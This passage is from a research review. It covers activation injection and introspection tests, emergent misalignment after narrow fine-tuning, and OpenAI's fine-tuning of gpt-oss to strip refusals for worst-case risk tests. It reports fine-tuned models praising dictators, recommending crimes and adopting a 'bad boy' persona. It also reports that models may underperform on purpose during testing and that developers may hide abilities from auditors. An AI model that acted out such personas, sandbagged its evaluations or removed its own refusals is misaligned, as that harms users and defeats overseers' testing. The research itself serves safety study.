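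A model that ignored injections would score about zero. The version after supervised fine-tuning scored below zero because it claimed detection less often when there was an injection, so its answers did depend on the injection, but in the wrong direction. This could be partly because injections made some answers incoherent, but a negative score doesn't show that the model had no internal sign of the injection.

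### A circuit that holds back "no"

Macar and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned Gemma model reaches its answer. They used a tool that breaks the computation in a layer into many simpler units, called features. Some features in late layers, which they call gates, push the model towards answering "no" and are most active when there is no injection. Very many features in earlier layers respond to different kinds of injection, and together they suppress the gates.

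When the researchers set the gates back to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Switching off the earlier features that suppress the main gate roughly doubled that gate's activity. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation, because each changes one part of the circuit and shows the effect on the next part or on the answer.

Macar and colleagues say in their summary that the circuit is absent from base models. But they report that the most important gate still responded to injections in the base model, though the response was "substantially weaker", and that the pattern was absent in two other gates. They conclude that later training developed the gating mechanism rather than bringing out an existing one.

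A less impressive explanation would also fit many of these results. Later training could give a model a firm habit of answering "no" to strange questions about itself, and any large disturbance, including an injection, could weaken that habit. The model would then sometimes answer "yes" and seem to detect the injection. The base model answers "yes" about four times in ten anyway, so it has no such habit to weaken.

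### The bias towards "yes"

An even simpler possibility is that steering makes a model say "yes" to everything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. At 40 combinations of layer and strength, it measured how much an injection raised the score of "yes" relative to "no", both for the question about injected thoughts and for control questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

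The two effects had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was close to zero. In that model, a general bias towards "yes" entirely explained the apparent detection. An appendix to the paper interprets the same figures as evidence of genuine detection, but that can't be right if answers to the control questions shifted by the same amount.

Larger models behaved differently. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 did not say "yes" more often to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 20 control questions, with 750 injection trials per question. The models said "yes" less than 3% of the time to most questions they normally answered with "no". One exception was the question of whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, to which it said "yes" 22.7% of the time.

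The bias was larger when Lederman and Mahowald asked stranger questions in the same format as the injection test. At one layer and strength, Qwen claimed to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. At the layers they examined most closely, Qwen reported actual injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias explains only part of the effect there. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into a different model, which it had no way to detect, as an injection into itself.

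Macar and colleagues offer further evidence against the claim that steering simply pushes the model towards "yes". They subtracted one concept's vector from another's, injected the result, and then injected its opposite. If detection depended on a single direction that favours "yes", the model should have detected at most one of the two. Among concepts that the model often detected, it detected both injections in 23.3% of pairs. This rules out the simplest version of the bias, but not a fragile habit of saying "no", which disturbances in opposite directions could both weaken.

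The controls are the better evidence against that explanation, because models also firmly answer "no" when asked whether humans can breathe underwater, and injections rarely changed that answer. But a "no" about a familiar fact may be harder to change than a "no" about the model's own activations, and the answers about hands and cows suggest that it is.

### What the model detects

Even when a model correctly reports that a concept was injected, it often can't identify the concept. In the experiments by Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen guessed "apple" in 74.8% of the 4,733 cases in which it named a specific wrong concept. Its wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected.

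Correct guesses also came later, about 15 to 43 words into the answer depending on the layer, compared with about 12 words for wrong ones. When the researchers stopped steering before the answer began, Qwen reported injections almost as often but named the concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. They conclude that the model can detect something unusual without identifying it, and that continued steering later pushes it towards the right word.

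Lederman and Mahowald had earlier argued for the stronger claim that the model had direct access to its own state, because at some layers it reported injections into itself much more often than injections into another model. But the prompt about another model was also longer. When they asked about the model itself in a similarly long prompt, it reported injections less often too, and they withdrew the argument.

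In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question whether the models detect injections specifically or just anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had passed the original test, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When the models were given a third option, to report that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama's answers were close to chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

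An instruction to be obsessed with something also changes a model's activations, so a model can understandably report an injection by mistake when its only other option is to say that nothing happened. The failure with three options is harder to excuse. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the original test can't establish introspection, not that models lack it. A simple detector that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activations became unusually large would pass that test without representing anything about the model's own thoughts.

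Whether this deserves to be called introspection matters less for understanding what fine-tuning adds. The instruction-tuned models that pass the test respond differently when there is an injection. The pre-trained models did not do so correctly when researchers asked them the same question, but a different question gives a different result.

### Base models can say where

A bias towards "yes" can't help a model say which of several sentences researchers disturbed. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave models two sentences and disturbed the activations of one, either by adding random noise or by using dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Unlike a vector for "bread", neither disturbance has a meaning that could leak into the answer.

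The pre-trained version of OLMo-3.1-32B could already identify which sentence researchers had disturbed, and was almost always right when they considered only its scores for the answers A and B. But when they showed it one sentence and asked whether that sentence had been disturbed, its yes-or-no answers were at chance. A tester who asked only the yes-or-no question would have concluded that the pre-trained model had no trace of the ability.

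Fornasiere and colleagues also followed the yes-or-no answers through later training. After supervised fine-tuning, the model said "yes" more often as the disturbance got stronger. DPO then made it say "no" more often, with or without a disturbance, but did not make it less sensitive to the difference. After DPO, the model also said "no" more often to questions it couldn't answer, such as whether a coin had landed on heads. This supports the idea that preference training changes how readily a model says "yes", as well as or instead of its ability to detect a change.

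The result for supervised fine-tuning seems to conflict with Macar and colleagues' table, where the same stage gave a negative score. The two studies used different disturbances and prompts, so a model may respond correctly to noise in a sentence and still fail when someone injects a concept.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences by injecting a vector and tested whether the model could find it, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The pre-trained OLMo 3 32B found the altered sentence 89.6% of the time when they injected a strong vector at the first layer. When they injected a vector of the same relative strength at a slightly later layer, it was right only 37.7% of the time.

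A linear probe trained to find the altered sentence from the model's activations was right 98.3% of the time after only 8.4 billion tokens of pre-training, while the model's own answers were at chance. The information was in the activations long before the model could report it. Even with random weights, before any pre-training, the probe scored 37.2%.

That last result shows why finding information inside a model is not the same as finding a latent ability. A network passes traces of a disturbance from layer to layer because of how it is built. A trained probe can read these traces, but the model has to learn to read them. Rubin and colleagues also note that their probe doesn't show whether the model uses the same traces when it answers.

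### Training on the test itself

Hahami and colleagues trained models directly to locate injections and describe the result as "unlocking" an existing capacity. They started with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions, so the results don't show what the pre-trained versions could do.

Each training example contained ten numbered sentences with an injection in one of them, and the model learned to give the number of that sentence. The 1-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 9.6%, about the chance level of 10%, to 60.6%. The test used concepts that had not appeared in training, so the model had not just memorised particular vectors. But the test sentences came from the same pool of 100 as the training sentences.

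Hahami and colleagues then tested the model on a task they had not trained, in which it had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Chance on this task is 50%. The highest average score was 52.2%, up from 30.2% before training, and came from a version that had also learned to name the injected concept. The version that reached 60.6% at locating injections scored only 47.8% on the comparison.

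The starting score of 30.2% is odd because the researchers tested every pair in both orders, so a model that ignored the injections should have scored about 50%. A score well below that suggests that the model tended to pick the weaker injection, and that training mainly removed this tendency. At the best combination of layer and strengths, both trained versions scored 100%, compared with 49.9% before training. Some of the training carried over to the new task, but only in some settings, and the average score gives little support for the idea that the model has a general ability to read its own activations.

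The word "unlocks" is easier to justify for the larger models. The 3- and 8-billion-parameter models already located injections perfectly at their best settings, and training made them succeed in more settings. Before training, the 1-billion-parameter model never got above 15.4% at any setting. Training then gave it about 2,000 examples with the correct answer. These could provide up to about 6,600 bits of information, which may well be enough to teach a simple rule for finding a disturbance.

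Macar and colleagues have a better case for calling their result elicitation. They left the instruction-tuned Gemma model's weights unchanged and trained only one vector, which they added to its activations in the same way for every prompt. Detection of concepts left out of the training rose by about 75 percentage points, with no false positives. Because the vector, like Le and colleagues' edit, is the same for every prompt, it can't supply the answers, so the model must already have had most of the machinery. Hahami and colleagues trained about 11 million added parameters in their smallest model, which gave the training much more capacity to create new machinery.

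Rubin and colleagues' probe learned from only 288 labelled trials at a time, yet it located injections well above chance even in a network that had learned nothing. Labelled examples can therefore teach a system to read out a disturbance even if it had no earlier ability to report it. To show that training had unlocked an existing ability in the small Llama model, researchers would need a control model like the one in the story experiment.

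## Broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning

Most of the behaviours covered so far are abilities. Harmful behaviour is more often a tendency, so the question here is whether fine-tuning can make a model threaten people unprompted when neither its answers before fine-tuning nor the fine-tuning data contained any threats.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues took models already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned them on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security hole. The models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. When the requests explained that the same insecure code was for a security course, this broad change largely disappeared, so the code can't have been the whole cause.

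Researchers have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, whether it is safe and well-meaning) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 for alignment. After training on the insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards to show interesting behaviour, so the 6% is the better guide to how far the misbehaviour spread.

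The models showed little or no sign of broad misbehaviour before the harmful fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the eight-question experiment in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. GPT-4o's average alignment score was 93.2 before fine-tuning, 95.7 after training on secure code and 67.7 after training on insecure code. Nadaf counted no misaligned answers among 400 from a smaller Qwen model before harmful fine-tuning.

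All these starting models had been through instruction tuning, which usually includes training to be harmless. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found the effect seemed to arise in a pre-trained model too. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this with unfinished sentences, which pre-trained models can complete without having learned to answer questions. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", an instruction-tuned DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down with a gun. Two pre-trained models, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Qwen3-30B-Base, also became more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two runs for each.

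### A character the model already knew

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment with personas, the characters that a model learns to imitate in pre-training. A malicious or reckless author would offer insecure code without a warning. If fine-tuning on such code makes that character more active, the model's answers can change on every subject, because the character also has views on subjects other than code.

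This might take only a few examples. Suppose the odds start at one in a million that a malicious author, rather than a careful one, wrote the assistant's answers, and that a malicious author is ten times as likely to produce each piece of insecure code. If training worked like an update on evidence, six examples would make the odds even and eight would make them 100 to 1. Before training, 400 samples would almost certainly have shown no sign of the malicious author. If the request says that the code is for a security course, both authors would write it, so the odds would barely move. Fine-tuning isn't literally an update on evidence, but the calculation shows how a little information could select a character that the pre-trained model could already produce.

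In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder trained on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data. They then compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and used each as a steering vector.

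The feature with the strongest effect was named the "toxic persona" because it responded most to web text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. Several of the next nine strongest features responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Measuring this feature could also detect a change that the test questions missed. When only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, the toxic persona feature became more active, although the misalignment score stayed at 0%. Models fine-tuned on a larger share of bad examples also gave misaligned answers.

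Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from reinforcement learning too, when they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in a narrow field, such as car maintenance. A reward is a single number and can't specify a malicious character, so they suggest that training drew on something the model already represented. One of these models referred to itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

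### Web text and synthetic answers

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, August 2026) extended this work to four instruction-tuned models with downloadable weights. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. They almost never did so after fine-tuning on good advice in the same fields.

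They selected features that harmful fine-tuning had strengthened and whose descriptions suggested deception, sarcasm or a lack of restraint. About a fifth of these caused misaligned answers when added to a model that had not been through harmful fine-tuning. The strongest feature in each model produced misaligned answers at rates from 16% in Qwen2.5-7B to 62% in Gemma 3 27B. Harmful fine-tuning itself produced a rate of 35% in Gemma. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect, so the act of adding a feature doesn't by itself explain the result.

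Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking or cynical opinion pieces. They used these documents as a stand-in for the models' pre-training data, which the developers had not published, so the search shows what kind of text activates the features but not which text created them.

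Training the model again on such documents, from which it may have learned its villains, didn't reliably make it act like them. Vetter and colleagues tidied the human-written documents and gave each a matching prompt. Training on these made at most 4.6% of answers misaligned, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. Synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents worked better, making 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, with under 10% incoherent. Synthetic pairs based on random documents made 4.0% misaligned, so the subject matter contributed as well as the format.

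Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches a character learned in pre-training to the role of the assistant. The model had already learned about tyrants in pre-training, so a story about one adds little, whereas a tyrannical answer from an assistant shows how the assistant behaves. This would explain why the stories had so little effect. But another model wrote the synthetic pairs from material about villains and domination, so the pairs may have contained much of the harmful behaviour that later appeared. They are therefore weaker evidence of a latent character than insecure code is.

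Human writing can cause broad misalignment when it consists of answers to questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from StackOverflow, a site where users vote on each other's answers. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree. Since upvoted answers also had this effect, some of it may be general damage from fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o models fine-tuned on human-written data were misaligned mainly when they were also incoherent. Among the coherent models, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset, including one of insecure code.

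### Adding and removing a persona chosen in advance

A feature found by comparing a model before and after harmful fine-tuning might be a by-product of that training. Nadaf avoided this problem by choosing, before any harmful fine-tuning, which structure to test. The starting model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which gave no misaligned answers in 400.

Those 400 answers came from only eight questions, with 50 answers to each. The model's true rate on these questions was probably below 0.75%, but it could be different on other prompts. For example, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. The model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but it was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight when the prompt resembled the code training data.

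To find a persona in the untouched Qwen model, Nadaf had it write answers under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran the same text through the model twice, once with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and kept the four main directions of difference for each. Each set of four directions spans a subspace, a small part of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

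Nadaf then added the shared structure to the untouched model, or removed it from a model during or after harmful fine-tuning.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With random directions instead |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the subspace to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | None |
| Harmful fine-tuning with nothing removed | 27.7% | |
| Removing the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
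| Removing it only after fine-tuning, as the model answers | Reduced by about a third | No reduction |

The first row is good evidence that the behaviour was latent, since the model already had what it needed to give broadly misaligned answers but gave none in four hundred ordinary samples. But Nadaf derived the directions from instructions to be reckless, so adding them may be much like giving the model such an instruction. This result doesn't show that fine-tuning produces misalignment in the same way.

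The third row does not close this gap, because the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The share of answers that followed the training fell from 90% to zero. If the model can't learn to give bad advice in one field, the experiment can't test whether bad advice would have spread to others. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may have removed the model's capacity to represent a character at all. The fourth row also suggests that the subspace is not the whole mechanism, because most of the misalignment survived when Nadaf removed the subspace after training.

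This evidence comes from a single model, which is an imperfect example of the original effect. When Nadaf trained it on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was presented as teaching material, 4.5% to 8.0% were misaligned, so the model did not show the contrast that Betley and colleagues found.

The model was also already instruction-tuned, so the persona could have come from pre-training or from later training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for pre-training, though in a different model. The study computed directions for traits such as evil and flattery from saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, but they kept changing and had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. Adding the early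 "evil" direction to the finished, instruction-tuned model still made its answers more evil. This shows that a model can represent malicious traits very early in pre-training. The study did not test emergent misalignment, so it does not show that harmful fine-tuning uses those representations.

### Rival explanations

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) still described the reason for such broad effects as contested. The main explanations differ on what researchers should find in a model before the harmful fine-tuning.

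| Explanation | What fine-tuning does | What to expect beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified persona | Makes a bad character from pre-training more active | Few or no misaligned answers, but internal directions that can produce them |
| Forgotten safety training | Undoes the training that made the model harmless | Misaligned answers in the pre-trained model, even if the instruction-tuned one gives none |
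| Collapse of personas | Damages the model's ability to keep characters apart | Perhaps no trace, since the damaged model need not resemble any earlier character |
| Training for too long or too strongly | Spreads the change beyond the narrow task | No firm prediction, since this explains when the behaviour appears rather than where it comes from |
| Conflict with the model's beliefs | Makes the model assert things it still represents as false | Correct beliefs that contradict the training answers |

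Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. One test used a harmful answer from the original experiments, in which a model wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The pre-trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the model later fine-tuned on insecure code gave this answer about the same probability, while the instruction-tuned model between them gave it a much lower one. On this view, the behaviour did not appear in the instruction-tuned model's samples because instruction tuning had suppressed it, and the harmful fine-tuning only removed that suppression.

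Losing safety training does not seem to fully explain this effect, because models without such training can also become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. It started with a misalignment score of 7%, limited to a few kinds of question. Fine-tuning on bad advice then made it broadly misaligned, to a degree similar to the safety-trained version. The two pre-trained models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because the effect appeared in only one run for each.

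A model that went back to its earlier state should also misbehave on the same questions as the pre-trained model. On their larger question sets, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found an average correlation of only about 0.3 across questions between the harmlessness scores of pre-trained and misaligned models, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation. The models' average scores also usually differed. Forgetting may therefore contribute, but it doesn't explain most of the pattern.

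The security-course experiment is also hard to explain as ordinary forgetting, which should happen whatever reason the user gives for wanting the code. Giordani answers that the two sets of examples push the model's parameters in different and sometimes opposing directions. In Nadaf's model, however, the first training step on either set pushed towards misaligned answers with nearly the same strength. The plain insecure code pushed harder, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two sets had in common.

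Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages the mechanism a model uses to play different characters. They gave models 100 personas and had each persona answer a questionnaire about morality ten times. After the models were trained on insecure code, their answers moved towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose an extreme rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Repeated answers from the same persona also became less consistent in all four model families. Scores on a general knowledge test showed no clear loss, so the models had not simply become worse at everything.

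In Qwen3-235B, the activations for different personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. This fits the idea of a collapse, but the comparison used one training run of each kind, and nobody has shown that the collapse causes the misaligned answers. Training on secure code also made the personas' answers much less consistent, without producing the same misalignment. Costa and Vicente say collapse may accompany a shift to a darker character, so their results don't rule out that fine-tuning amplified a persona.

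Schreiber and Goldstein put more weight on how strongly a developer trains the model. They trained 12 open models on insecure code, two runs each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both runs. In the runs that produced misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before it appeared, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. For GPT-4o, a lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all the task performance.

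These results show that learning to write insecure code does not always make a model broadly misaligned. Stronger training could either amplify a latent character or create a new tendency, so the results don't show that the misaligned behaviour was absent beforehand. Training on bad medical advice had a much more consistent effect. It made all 12 models misaligned, usually well before they had mastered the task. This is less surprising, because many of the test questions were about safety and harm, which are closer to medicine than to code.

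Results from longer training also weaken the claim that misalignment depends on a few particular features. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), penalising changes to selected harmful features prevented misalignment at first, but it returned as training continued. The further training may have produced the same behaviour in another way. Claims about reversing misalignment need similar care. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but that this effect depended largely on differences in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the model could become misaligned again.

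The most recent explanation comes from training on data with no harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the instruction-following model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. For mathematics, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on slightly wrong answers, compared with over 60% after training on the most absurd ones. The less the model had believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became.

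They then taught the model single false facts using two sets of examples. The first came from a model told to assert the false fact, and the second described a world in which the fact was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of 12 facts, and models trained on it generally believed the falsehood more. Persona vectors detected that both sets were false but did not indicate which would cause more misalignment. This is a problem for predicting misalignment from persona measurements of the data. The persona account itself may still hold, because a speaker who knowingly says false things is also a kind of character, and the models' measured dishonesty rose as the answers became more wrong.

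### Changing what came before

Changing the pre-training tests where the behaviour comes from more directly than measuring a finished model does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data differed in what it included about AI, including one trained with text about AI filtered out. Before the harmful fine-tuning, some models gave far fewer misaligned answers than others. All four were misaligned after fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets, so a low rate beforehand gave no protection. This doesn't show that fine-tuning created the behaviour from nothing, because the filtered data may still have contained plenty of malicious human characters.

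Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, had full control over a small model's pre-training. Each of their artificial tasks had two valid answers, one of which they arbitrarily labelled misaligned. After pre-training, they taught the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then trained it to give the misaligned answer to one task in one setting. For a hard task, the misaligned answers spread more widely when pre-training had contained more of them, but the amount made little difference for an easy task. The hard-task result supports the idea that earlier exposure matters, though choosing between two harmless answers is much simpler than adopting a malicious character.

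A stronger test would use a capable model whose pre-training text contained no malicious characters. If it still became broadly malicious after training on insecure code, the tendency could not have come from characters in its pre-training text. Such a model would be hard to build, because history, news and fiction are full of people who do harm.

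## What safety testers can conclude when fine-tuning finds nothing

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. If the model shows no such ability, they may release it with fewer safeguards. That decision is sound only if the test would have revealed the ability in a model that had it.

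Prompting alone often can't give that assurance. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can score zero on questions it is able to answer. People also keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round such training, so Greenblatt and colleagues regard the results of current techniques as a lower bound on what a model can do. They add that a developer might hide a model's abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. That gives outside testers such as government institutes another reason to train models themselves, as researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations did in the contest with planted abilities.

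Attackers can also train a model if they have its weights. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), tests of a model with published weights should therefore cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify it, including fine-tuning.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, which has about 117 billion parameters, before the company released it. They tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and kept the resulting versions private.

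The testers started from a nearly finished version of the model that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning and safety training. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology material out of the pre-training text and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant data and between one and ten million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

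Reinforcement learning rewarded one version for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. The biology version was also trained to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

| Test | Human yardstick | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts |
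| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | 80% (experts' most common answers) | Below the yardstick |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the yardstick |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below the yardstick |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | None | Slightly better than before, but within the margin of error |
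| Five simulated computer networks | None | No successes without hints |

A tester who only prompted the released model with the questions about biological threats would have recorded a score of about zero, because the model always refused. After training, it scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing, so the training seems to have taught it little new biology.

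Neither training the model not to refuse nor training it with a browser helped much in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tests, and 74% of the time the model didn't try to use the browser, even after training with one. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as giving up too early or managing time badly. Supervised fine-tuning on another OpenAI model's successful solutions brought no improvement.

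Wallace and colleagues also estimated what repeated tries could achieve, by fitting a curve to the scores on the professional-level puzzles:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on one try. If $\alpha$ is 1, the tries are independent, and a lower value means they tend to fail together. If $p$ is 20%, for example, reaching 75% takes about six tries when $\alpha$ is 1 and about 39 when it is 0.5. For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reached 75% at 367 tries. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the model could solve many puzzles it usually failed, in a number of tries that some attackers could make.

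### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned models did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues based their own assessment largely on comparisons with other models. OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below the threshold, beat fine-tuned gpt-oss on every internal biology test except the multiple-choice one, where o3 scored one point lower.

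Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these scored as well or nearly as well as gpt-oss did before its extra training. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. They did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what open models could do.

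We can conclude less from the low scores because the tests are small. If the 52 questions about unpublished protocols are like a random sample, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it would not establish that a model was worse than the experts, who scored 36.4%. Failure on all five simulated networks is consistent with success on up to 45% of similar networks, however many times the model tried each of the five.

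The study also left out further pre-training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which is the training most likely to supply missing facts. Wallace and colleagues list restoring those documents as a possible source of further gains. They suspect that extra biology text would bring no quick gains, because o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, did about equally well. But halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* needed hundreds of millions of tokens to recover what they lacked.

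METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. By its count, OpenAI carried out eight and partly addressed one more. For example, OpenAI added training data closer to the protocol tests, where the model was furthest behind experts. But OpenAI did not publish its criteria for High capability, so outsiders can't tell how far below the threshold the model was.

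OpenAI also excluded better-resourced actors from the review, such as a biology company that retrained the model heavily and published the new weights. METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its account, so the review was not fully independent.

### What the companies' policies require

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions for capability elicitation in seven companies' policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These three policies differ in how clearly they call for fine-tuning.

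OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases testing on the access outsiders will have. Testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, and fine-tune the model if OpenAI will release the weights. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's ability, because the methods keep improving. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, testers should find a method that overcomes this or use a cautious upper estimate of its ability.

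The framework is less strict about models that OpenAI fine-tunes itself. If the original model was below the High threshold, a fine-tuned version normally needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. The exemption makes sense for light training that changes a model's style, but it is harder to defend for long reinforcement learning, which can make a model succeed at tasks it almost never managed before.

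Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for evaluations to use appropriate supporting software, computing power and "other augmentations". These could include fine-tuning, though the passage doesn't mention it. The framework warns that others may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing risk. Google also checks later versions of a model for meaningful new capabilities after further training.

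Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a report every three to six months on its evaluations and its reasoning about risk, but does not prescribe particular tests. For the most dangerous abilities, it recommends that developers make a strong case for safety that also covers attackers with stolen or modified weights. The threat therefore includes further training, and testers have to decide how to measure what that training could add.

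In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes one model in two forms. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested under its scaling policy, has the relevant safeguards lifted. Testers who use a version like Mythos 5 avoid mistaking blocked answers for a lack of ability, but their results don't show what an attacker could add by training the model.

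When tests leave the answer open, a developer can assume that the ability is present. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule that out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model.

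### Missing an ability or creating one

A fine-tuning test can miss an ability because the testers drew too few samples, used poor demonstrations or had too small a budget. It can also teach the model a new ability that the testers then wrongly report as hidden. Training for longer on more examples tends to make the first error less likely but the second more likely.

When a model's weights are open, it matters less whether fine-tuning brought out an existing ability or created a new one, because an attacker could run the same training. Missing an ability is the more serious error here, since the developer can't take the weights back.

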